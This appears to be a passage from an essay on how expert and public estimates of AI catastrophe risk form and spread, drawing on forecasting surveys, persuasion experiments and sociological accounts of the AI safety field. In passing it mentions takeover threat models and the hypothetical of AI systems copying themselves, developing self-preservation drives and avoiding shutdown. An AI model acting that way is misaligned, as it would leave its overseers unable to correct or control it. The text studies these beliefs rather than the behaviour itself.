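Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run for US intelligence. The institute surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so changes in the answers are less likely to result from changes in who replied.

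The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 survey wave. A second wave followed in May and June.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that before 2100 most panel members agree that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year in which AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
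| Chance that by 2050 AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% |
| Chance that the US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The first two rows need to be read together because the 2050 date is conditional on the panel eventually agreeing. The expert figures therefore imply only about a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) that it will have agreed by then. The definition was also strict, requiring the system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

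The median expert forecasts a 2 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid. Weighting these by a 70 per cent chance of slow progress and a 30 per cent chance of rapid progress, and ignoring anything in between, gives a single figure of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 per cent. This is close to AI Impacts' 5 per cent, but the two figures cover different outcomes. AI Impacts would count a loss of control that killed nobody, which falls below the one-tenth threshold used here, and might not count a plague that killed a fifth of humanity, which exceeds it.

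In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a large one. Carlsmith and Soares have much the same disagreement about disempowerment.

In the first report from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 23 per cent probability that AI progress by 2030 would be "rapid". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the question had instead asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. A forecaster might answer 23 per cent because she sees a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose "rapid", or because she is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23 per cent of her colleagues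 to call it rapid anyway. The institute changed the language of its report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

### Expert opinion as an argument

Figures like these are good evidence only if the experts' opinions have some reliable connection with the truth, as Klement's account of inherited beliefs implies. People often cite the figures as a reason for concern in themselves, arguing that if thousands of experts see a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would be reckless for anyone else to assume there is none.

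AI researchers know how training works and how often it goes wrong, which is relevant to some steps of the case. They have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous AI, or whether a damaged civilisation would recover, and the takeover and misuse arguments are weakest at these steps. Many researchers have not studied the arguments, either. Only 10 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and in Severin Field's 2025 survey most of the AI experts had never heard of instrumental convergence. This weakens Grace's defence against non-response in one respect, because although the respondents who had hardly considered the subject are the best evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5 per cent median, their guesses are worth the least as expert judgement. Those who had thought a lot about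 it gave a median of 9 per cent to the extinction questions, though they may have done so much thinking because they were already worried.

Superforecasters have proven their skill on questions that resolved within a few years, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. In Karger's study, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts. Their general caution about dramatic claims might make them accurate, or it might mislead them about a technology with few precedents. One early test suggests that both groups have underestimated the speed of AI progress. A survey in spring 2026 asked them to forecast the longest software task, measured in expert working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters.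 On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters who underestimate the speed of progress may still be right about its dangers, but the experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe rise fivefold when they assume rapid progress.

The number of experts matters less than it seems. Averaging many guesses cancels out errors that are independent of each other, but leaves any error that everyone shares. If each pair of opinions has errors with a correlation of *r*, then *n* opinions are worth only this many independent ones:

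*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

AI Impacts asked 1,321 people its broadest extinction question. If, to take an illustrative figure, the correlation between their errors were 0.1, their combined estimate would be about as reliable as one from ten independent experts. Some correlation is likely, because they had read the same news about ChatGPT and the same open letters that year. Their interests may also have pushed them in the same direction. Anyone who expects AI to be a disaster has a reason not to build it, and building it for a living gives people a reason to think it is safe. Safety researchers face roughly the opposite pressures. Neither group's median is close to zero, which makes the figures somewhat more credible, although both groups may have absorbed the same arguments.

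Other evidence of expert opinion doesn't come from a proper sample. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatures show that at least that many insiders were willing to endorse the warning publicly, but not what share of insiders agree, because nobody counted those who read the statement and declined. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A well-informed person's warning can be worth more than a hundred hasty survey answers, mainly because others can ask for the reasons and check them.

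Opinion may also have shifted since the large surveys. In 2023, 35 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 per cent said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The 2023 survey did not offer stopping as an option, so wording may again explain part of the difference.

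A median of 5 per cent refutes the claim that only outsiders and eccentrics take the danger seriously, and it gives someone who knows nothing else about AI a reason not to treat the risk as zero. It cannot show that the risk is 5 per cent rather than 0.5, because the answers depend so much on the question. It also cannot show which argument is strongest, because respondents did not have to give one. AI Impacts came closest to asking for one when it asked which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems would have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one of these, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. Many of these researchers apparently thought disaster was a real possibility while doubting a central premise of the takeover argument, at least for the next twenty years.

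The median answer is less informative to a reader who has already studied the arguments. If the experts formed their views from the same arguments, counting those views as further evidence would count the arguments twice. The experts' answers are most useful where they draw on something the reader lacks, such as years of watching training runs fail. This would be easier to identify if respondents described those observations as well as giving a number.

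## Does meeting the arguments change minds?

A pollster can measure how an argument changes people's opinions by asking them for an estimate, showing them the argument and asking again. Nathan Young and a co-author did this with about 570 Americans in 2024. At first, they just wanted to see whether the arguments they found least compelling would also fail to persuade the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes the results.

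Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again. Ten of the arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The pollsters introduced the eleventh, a control, as another argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

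| Argument | In brief | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | People given far more power may choose futures that others find catastrophic | Among the largest |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands | Among the largest |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | Among the largest |
| Second species | AI will dominate people as people dominate other animals | In between |
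| Competent non-aligned agents | Very capable AIs with bad goals end up directing the future | In between |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AIs that make them better | In between |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work, so they do unintended things | Among the smallest |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that leaves everyone worse off | Among the smallest |
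| Large impacts | Very large changes tend to bring large risks | Among the smallest |
| Music (control) | AI will contribute a lot to music production | Third from bottom |
| Expert opinion | Experts give extinction or disempowerment a real chance | Bottom |

In the main round of 500 people, 65 per cent gave the same probability before and after, 20 per cent (about 100 people) raised it and 15 per cent (about 75) lowered it. Among those who read a real argument, the average rose 1.3 percentage points from about 24 per cent. If the 175 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in fourteen, so even the overall direction is not quite certain. The ranking of the arguments is even less certain, because only about 45 people read each one. The pollsters called it a "small and scrappy poll" that they had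 not carefully analysed or checked for errors.

Every argument got an average rating between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was, and the music argument came third from the top. The pollsters took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* suggested more charitably that it was a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music, and that participants may have rated it as that. But some answers are hard to explain this way, such as that of one person who rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their probability from 26 per cent to zero.

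The argument from expert opinion may also have come last because of the figure it used. It gave 5 per cent as an example of what experts believe, and most people who typed a number or used a slider had probably started higher. Someone who dropped from 24 per cent to 15 after reading it had been persuaded, but that drop lowers the argument's score in the poll.

### Buttons, sliders and counterarguments

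The pollsters let people answer by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5 to 25 per cent. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice, so some of the recorded changes may not be real changes of mind. People with buttons gave much lower probabilities before they had read anything. Young suspected that buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem acceptable. Bensinger had suspected the same of the 2020 survey of safety researchers.

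Counterarguments made a larger difference. In the first round, a few short ones appeared under each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. The pollsters then removed the counterarguments, and probabilities went up overall. Some of the counterarguments were quite slight. For example, *Ten arguments* lists against the second species argument that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. A reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, to see whether people were responding to its content or merely to its presence.

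Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but a public event at Harvard in March 2026 came fairly close. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected beforehand from colleagues and AI safety researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

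So counterarguments need not lower people's estimates when a practised speaker is there to answer them. But this audience was very different from AI Impacts' sample. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their initial estimates were twice as high. Some may also have raised their answers out of courtesy to Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Confidence rose too, most among people who had heard little about the subject before. Theirs rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale in about an hour, which seems a lot for a question on which specialists disagree so widely.

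### Field's survey of AI experts

AI researchers might react differently from the public, since they can check some of the premises themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

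Many people did not fit neatly into the clusters. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

In Field's detailed results, 21 per cent of experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The paper's abstract instead gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it. Another 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and Field does not separate the two. So at least 37 per cent knew a little about it, and the survey does not show that most experts had never come across the term. They may also have known the idea under another name, because 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation and control drives will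 emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

People who knew the term were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Familiarity with the term went along with about 5 per cent of the variation in views on risk (the square of the correlation), so nearly all the disagreement was between people who were equally familiar with it.

Even this weak link may come largely from a handful of people. About 9 per cent of the sample, ten people at most, were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They rated "catastrophic risks are overstated" about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on a five-point scale. Suppose, as a guess, that they also scored 2 points higher on familiarity, measured from 0 to 4, and that familiarity had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.3. Field gives a standard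 deviation of 1.19 for the answers about risk. If familiarity and concern were completely unrelated within each group, the whole sample would still show a correlation of:

−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.18

Partway through the survey, each expert read a short, randomly chosen passage from Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* or, as a control, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that people hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. The study could also have missed a moderate effect, since only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Some respondents gave reasons for their resistance. One compared the forecast they had read to the older mistake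 of assuming that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person.

### Conversations with machine learning researchers

An interviewer can respond to objections in a way that a five-minute passage can't. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who works on getting AI researchers interested in safety, interviewed 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that opinion was fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid. Those who rejected them often said that developers would test systems before release, or would not design objectives that cause the problem. Seventeen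 people said they were more worried about misuse.

Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These effects are much larger than any found with written passages, and non-response is unlikely to explain them, because 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted replied. But Gates asked only whether there had been a lasting effect, not what it was, so a researcher who had thought about the arguments and decided they were wrong could truthfully have said yes. There was also no comparison group, and respondents were answering the person who had interviewed them.

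*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) found that sympathy for the two arguments during the interview did not predict a lasting effect or new action. None of the people who later did something new at work had said then that they would be interested in alignment research. People who said they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect, with a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 who answered both questions.

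When Gates asked people about doing alignment research, they mostly wanted to know whether there was a specific problem close to their existing work. Some who were not interested gave reasons unrelated to whether the danger was real, such as having other skills or priorities. An argument can therefore convince people that the danger is real without leading any of them to work on it.

### Does knowledge produce concern?

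Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching people the arguments should make them more worried. But the link between familiarity and worry would also appear if people read the research because they were already worried.

An older experiment found signs of both. Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their date of birth. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether the universe is a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. All the AI essays raised concern more than the placebo did, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. Because the essays were assigned by chance, reading them must have caused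 the difference, although some people may just have been polite to a writer they liked. Among the same readers, knowledge of AI risk and concern about it had a correlation of 0.47. Alexander thought one probable reason was that people study the subject because they already think it matters.

In more recent trials, reading also changed some opinions. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The first result is more reliable because the researchers asked the same question before and after the reading, but changed the questions about testing. The results were inconclusive for the belief closest to the takeover argument, that humans might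 lose control of AI.

At Harvard, people who already knew a lot about AI risk did not start out more worried than newcomers. This may not count against either explanation, because the audience was self-selected. If people came because they were either already worried or already well read, a link between knowledge and worry that exists in the wider population could be missing among attendees. After the event, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The experts may have been better at spotting weaknesses, or they may have heard nothing new.

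People who try the literature and find it weak may also stop reading before they reach the specialised terms, so a survey would class them as unfamiliar with arguments they have in fact rejected. Sceptics can also use Field's reasoning to argue that ignorance of how AI works produces the worry, since his most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning concepts. Gates's data point the other way, since researchers who found the two arguments invalid tended to have a lower h-index, a measure of how often others cite someone's papers. None of these correlations can show that ignorance explains either side's beliefs.

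The evidence best supports the view that knowledge raises concern slightly, and that interest in the subject accounts for much of the rest. Reading about extinction also does not seem to make people less worried about AI's other risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Respondents were much more concerned about AI's immediate risks than about existential ones, and headlines about catastrophe did not distract them from the immediate ones. This is further evidence against the Distraction Argument, at least for the public.

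### Eighty hours of argument

Short essays and single conversations may be too brief to be a fair test. Karger and others designed their 2022 study to give participants more opportunity to persuade each other. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

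In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks they read, argued online and by video, and looked for the questions their disagreement depended on. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

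Even the small change in estimates was only partly due to argument. Of six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed it to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so they had not misunderstood each other.

They also found no event before 2030 that would settle much of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could do things like copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The deeper disagreement was about starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried group started from the extinctions of large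 mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

However, the gap nearly closed when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the worried group 40. The question about 2100 had counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Some of the sceptics also thought that a 1 per cent risk was high. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous is therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong.

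If one side had a better forecasting record, outsiders could give its opinions more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored the 38 tournament questions that had been settled. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI progress. They gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much long-term risk they saw.

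### Whether the persuasive arguments are the strong ones

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the substance of what they read. Hou and colleagues gave most of their 815 participants neutral articles about AI, half of them rewritten so that the systems seemed to think and decide like people. The rewriting made little or no difference to opinions, whereas the packet about catastrophe did change them. AI Impacts' pollsters also noticed that the arguments they considered worst did roughly worst with the public. But they had helped to write all ten arguments, and may have put more care into the ones they believed.

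But alarming content can move people whether or not it is true, and different audiences favour different arguments. AI Impacts' participants responded most to arguments about human activity getting out of control, including people misusing power or weapons. These arguments have good evidence of serious harm but much weaker evidence that the harm would be existential, and participants had no reason to distinguish serious harm from existential harm.

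*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate introductions to AI safety for how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. They rated a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest. They rated Carlsmith's argument lowest, although it sets out its premises and probabilities more openly than almost anything else in the literature. Researchers complained that materials were too philosophical, too speculative or too focused on existential risk. Commenters pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention existential risk, so readers could agree with all of them without changing what they do.

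Another commenter suggested starting researchers on uncontroversial ideas and letting them work out the implications. Someone else found this alarming, because the technique would work just as well for a false conclusion. The person who suggested it replied that he would be happy for sceptics to use it on him, and that he would expect the truest arguments to win if everyone used it. That depends on people being able to tell good arguments from bad ones, which these studies have hardly tested.

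Researchers could test directly, at little expense, whether an argument's soundness affects how many people it persuades. They could write two versions of the takeover argument, one complete and one with a necessary premise removed or a known error added, and show each to half of a large sample. If both versions persuaded people equally, the number of people an argument had converted would be no evidence that it was sound. The same trial should include a strong and a flawed version of the case for not worrying.

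## How conviction forms and spreads in the field

Outside experiments, people rarely encounter an argument about AI on its own. They hear it from a friend, in a reading group or on a forum, and learn at the same time who believes it and who is hiring. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the people who pass these arguments on as an "epistemic community", meaning one that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: online community-building (career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

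Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models to reduce the risks from AI. The student later realises a single community has shaped most of these decisions. In the funder's 2023 survey, more respondents named university groups than any other influence on their careers, which fits this account.

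Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in any depth. Their paper therefore can't show that AI safety is more inward-looking than other young fields, most of which also have their own jargon and recruiters. A close-knit community can also be right. Whether its agreement is good evidence depends on how its members came to agree.

### Selection into the field

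Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments equally carefully and end up in five equal groups, which put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 per cent. Only those who say 10 per cent or more go to work on AI risk. The mean estimate in the field is then 20 per cent, while the whole population has a mean of 9.6 per cent and a median of 5 per cent, even though nobody has reasoned badly or influenced anyone else.

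An outsider who hears that the field's average is 20 per cent should ask what everyone who considered the arguments thought, including those who chose other work. A survey of the field can't show this, because it leaves out three of the five groups. Those groups are also hard to find elsewhere. Stefan Schubert has pointed out in an online discussion that people who expect AI to do neither much good nor much harm tend to stay out of the debate.

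The correction will be too large if joining depends less on worry than the outsider assumes. Suppose only half the recruits came through the filter, and the other half joined because of a friend or a job offer, whatever they thought of the risk. The field's mean is then 14.8 per cent. An outsider who assumes a strict filter and subtracts the same 10.4 points gets 4.4 per cent, less than half the population's true mean. Researchers cite friends and job offers so often in their own accounts that the real filter is probably far from strict.

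Discounting what researchers learned after they joined would also be a mistake. If their estimates rose during years of testing models, selection into the field would not explain the rise. Even a perfect correction for selection recovers only what people thought beforehand, which may be wrong. If the true risk is 30 per cent, for example, the people who joined were closer to it than those who did not.

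The 2022 forecasting tournament provides some indirect evidence of selection. Forty-two per cent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Selection may also have affected the superforecasters, because a forecaster who became very worried about AI might have changed career and no longer been available as a generalist.

People can also drop out while they are still hearing the arguments. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes Philip Trammell's model of this process. In the model, people hear a first round of arguments, and those who find it unconvincing leave. The rest raise objections and hear a second round, and so on. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe them, because only those already inclined to believe them stayed to listen.

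The effect is strongest when the case is a long chain of plausible steps. If there are ten steps and each person has an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting each one, about 107 of 1,000 people accept all ten. The other 893 each stopped at a step that four out of five people accept. Believers can truthfully say that nearly everyone who has heard the whole case agrees with it, and that each sceptic's objection looks mistaken to most people. Yet if everyone had to hear the whole case, almost nine in ten would reject at least one step.

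Noosphere89 quotes another writer who compares this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible first letter puts off the people who would have caused trouble later. In the same way, a sincere movement with one implausible early claim would hear fewer good objections to its later claims.

One reader of Trammell's model objected that people who stay long enough will eventually hear the weak arguments too, and leave. That would limit the damage, provided leaving late is as easy as leaving early. Another reader, Raemon, described holding back for years for fear that clever people were arguing for something false. Reading the critics' replies over about four years, and finding that they didn't address the main points, changed Raemon's mind. This is a sensible way to check for a filter, because it seeks out the people who dropped out. But it can mislead if the best critics don't write replies,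 and people who were never interested have little reason to write a careful rebuttal.

### Deference and information cascades

Selection needs no contact between people. Deference does, and it can turn a small amount of evidence into a large amount of agreement.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hint about it that is right 70 per cent of the time. Two people independently announce that their hints favour the claim. A third person's hint goes against it. That cancels one of the first two hints, so the third person should think the claim 70 per cent likely and agree. The third person would have agreed whatever their own hint was, so the fourth learns nothing from their agreement. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and should also agree, as should everyone after that.

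Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred people may endorse the claim, but their endorsements reflect only the first two hints, which make it about 84 per cent likely. Each person has behaved sensibly, but the group has not used the other 98 hints. When the claim is false, a cascade in its favour starts this way 9 per cent of the time. A cascade of dismissal can start in the same way if the first two people reject the claim.

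Deference is common in AI safety. Shlegeris chose an employer partly by counting the people he thought smarter than himself, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues' observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Some deference is unavoidable because nobody can check every result in machine learning, international relations and virology.

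There is less evidence of a full cascade. If everyone were copying a few early figures, their estimates should be close together, but the leaders who answered the 2026 summit poll ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. A cascade might still have persuaded people of something vaguer, such as that the risk is large enough to deserve a career. The lack of answers below 5 per cent is consistent with that, but selection would have produced the same result. It would help to ask newcomers for an estimate before they learn anyone else's, and again a year later. High first estimates would suggest selection, while later movement towards their colleagues' views would suggest deference.

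*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of adversarial testing, so that outsiders can check claims without trusting the people who make them. This would work well for experiments, but it would help less with an estimate like Carlsmith's 40 per cent for permanent disempowerment, because it has no dataset behind it to share.

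### Belonging and status

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought his strongly political upbringing resembled a religious one. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he recalls "a powerful feeling of unity with other believers" in things that most people regard as obviously false. People who work on AI risk likely feel something similar, because they think the world may end and their relatives may think they are being silly. Adam, the Harvard student who made most of his close friends in an AI safety reading group, would have had more to lose by changing his mind than someone who read the same papers alone.

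Two early-career researchers inside the community reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors after they published a critique of the methods of existential risk studies, a field that overlaps with AI safety. They and their colleagues had disagreed about whether the paper should come out, whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions, and whether the people they criticised would be upset. This is one case, and the paper was still published. But fear of such consequences can keep objections private, which leads other members to overestimate how many people agree with them.

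*Whose Safety?* (2026) calls AI safety a dynamic but insular community that developed mostly outside universities, with its own terminology and sources. Transformer suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual community avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is supposed to be criticism from people with no stake in the group.

Academic review may help less than this implies. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed journal and proceedings papers on existential risk from AI, drawn from two selective academic databases, and found many bold claims with little support. Some of the papers tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, which the takeover argument does not require. Few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large companies. The sample left out blogs, books and independent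 reports, where researchers published most of the threat models that the field argues about, so the review provides little evidence about whether Carlsmith's or Christiano's arguments are good.

Membership also affects which evidence people find convincing. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) studies the separation between research on AI safety, which it traces to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and research on AI ethics. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed experts from both sides, one participant described safety researchers as trying to get ahead of harms that seem very likely but have not yet happened. Someone trained to document injuries to real people will find this work speculative, while an accident-prevention specialist will think it negligent to wait for injuries. These habits come from professional training and would persist even if nobody cared about status.

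Some critics go further and criticize the field for its intellectual origins. *Whose Safety?* draws on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who connect AI safety to a set of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they trace to eugenics. These origins may strongly affect whose interests researchers notice. But they are weak evidence about whether AI will escape control because, as Klement pointed out, a disreputable source does not make a claim false. Grouping people by ideology can also mislead. Bareis and colleagues describe the investor Marc Andreessen as coming from the same longtermist movement as Bostrom, though Andreessen has publicly ridiculed the fear that AI will kill everyone.

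### Funding and jobs

Money can influence the field's convictions in two ways. It may tempt people to believe whatever keeps them employed. It can also pay people who are already worried about AI risk to write full time while those who aren't worried do other work, so that most published arguments favor worrying even if no individual has changed their mind.

Ahmed and colleagues emphasise the money that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. Its grants strengthened many organisations that work on AI risk and extended their influence over how outsiders think about AI. The fund dissolved when the FTX exchange went bankrupt, but the community was "still going strong" when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. This counts against the idea that the community's convictions depended on Bankman-Fried's money, although it is only a rough test because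 other funders remained, including Open Philanthropy.

When people online suggested that safety researchers have a financial interest in exaggerating the danger, others replied that hardly anyone who wanted to be rich or famous would choose this career. A MIRI staff member wrote that becoming more pessimistic had not brought the organisation more money, more staff or a better social life. Both are fair replies to the claim that researchers are tempted to exaggerate. People with machine learning skills can generally find well-paid work elsewhere, so few of them need the danger to be real to make a living. But a funder can skew the literature even if no researcher is tempted to exaggerate.

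Critics have also pointed out that no organisation works as hard at finding arguments against AI risk as MIRI does at finding arguments for it. The same MIRI staff member answered that, after decades of public debate, such an imbalance usually means that finding the other side's best points takes a few extra minutes. That is true of objections somebody has already written down, but not of those a paid sceptic would have found in a third year of full-time work. Open Philanthropy has sometimes paid for that kind of work, as when it funded sceptical forecasters to spend a median of 80 hours on the question.

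### The same forces among sceptics

The five groups also show how selection affects estimates among the people who build AI. Suppose that people who put the risk at 5 per cent or less are willing to build more powerful AI, and the rest refuse. The mean estimate is then 2.7 per cent among the builders and 20 per cent among safety researchers, although both professions started from the same evidence and the same population. A sceptic who discounts the safety researchers' estimate because of selection should discount the builders' estimate for the same reason.

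This filter is imperfect too. The Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* opens with a report for the US State Department in which many AI employees expressed concerns about the safety of their work and the incentives behind it. More than a thousand employees of leading companies signed the 2026 statement on pacing AI development. Some worried people, such as Carlsmith, join AI companies hoping to make the products safer, so a company's staff may include both people who see little danger and people who see a great deal.

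Developers have more money at stake than safety researchers do. Strict rules or a pause would cost them revenue, and an engineer whose wealth is in company shares has a reason to hope that the danger is small. But a company can also benefit financially from warning about the danger. Saying that a product could threaten civilisation advertises how powerful it is, and costly safety rules can hurt small competitors more than large ones. An outsider who knows only that a company wants to make money therefore can't tell whether its chief executive is more likely to overstate the danger or understate it.

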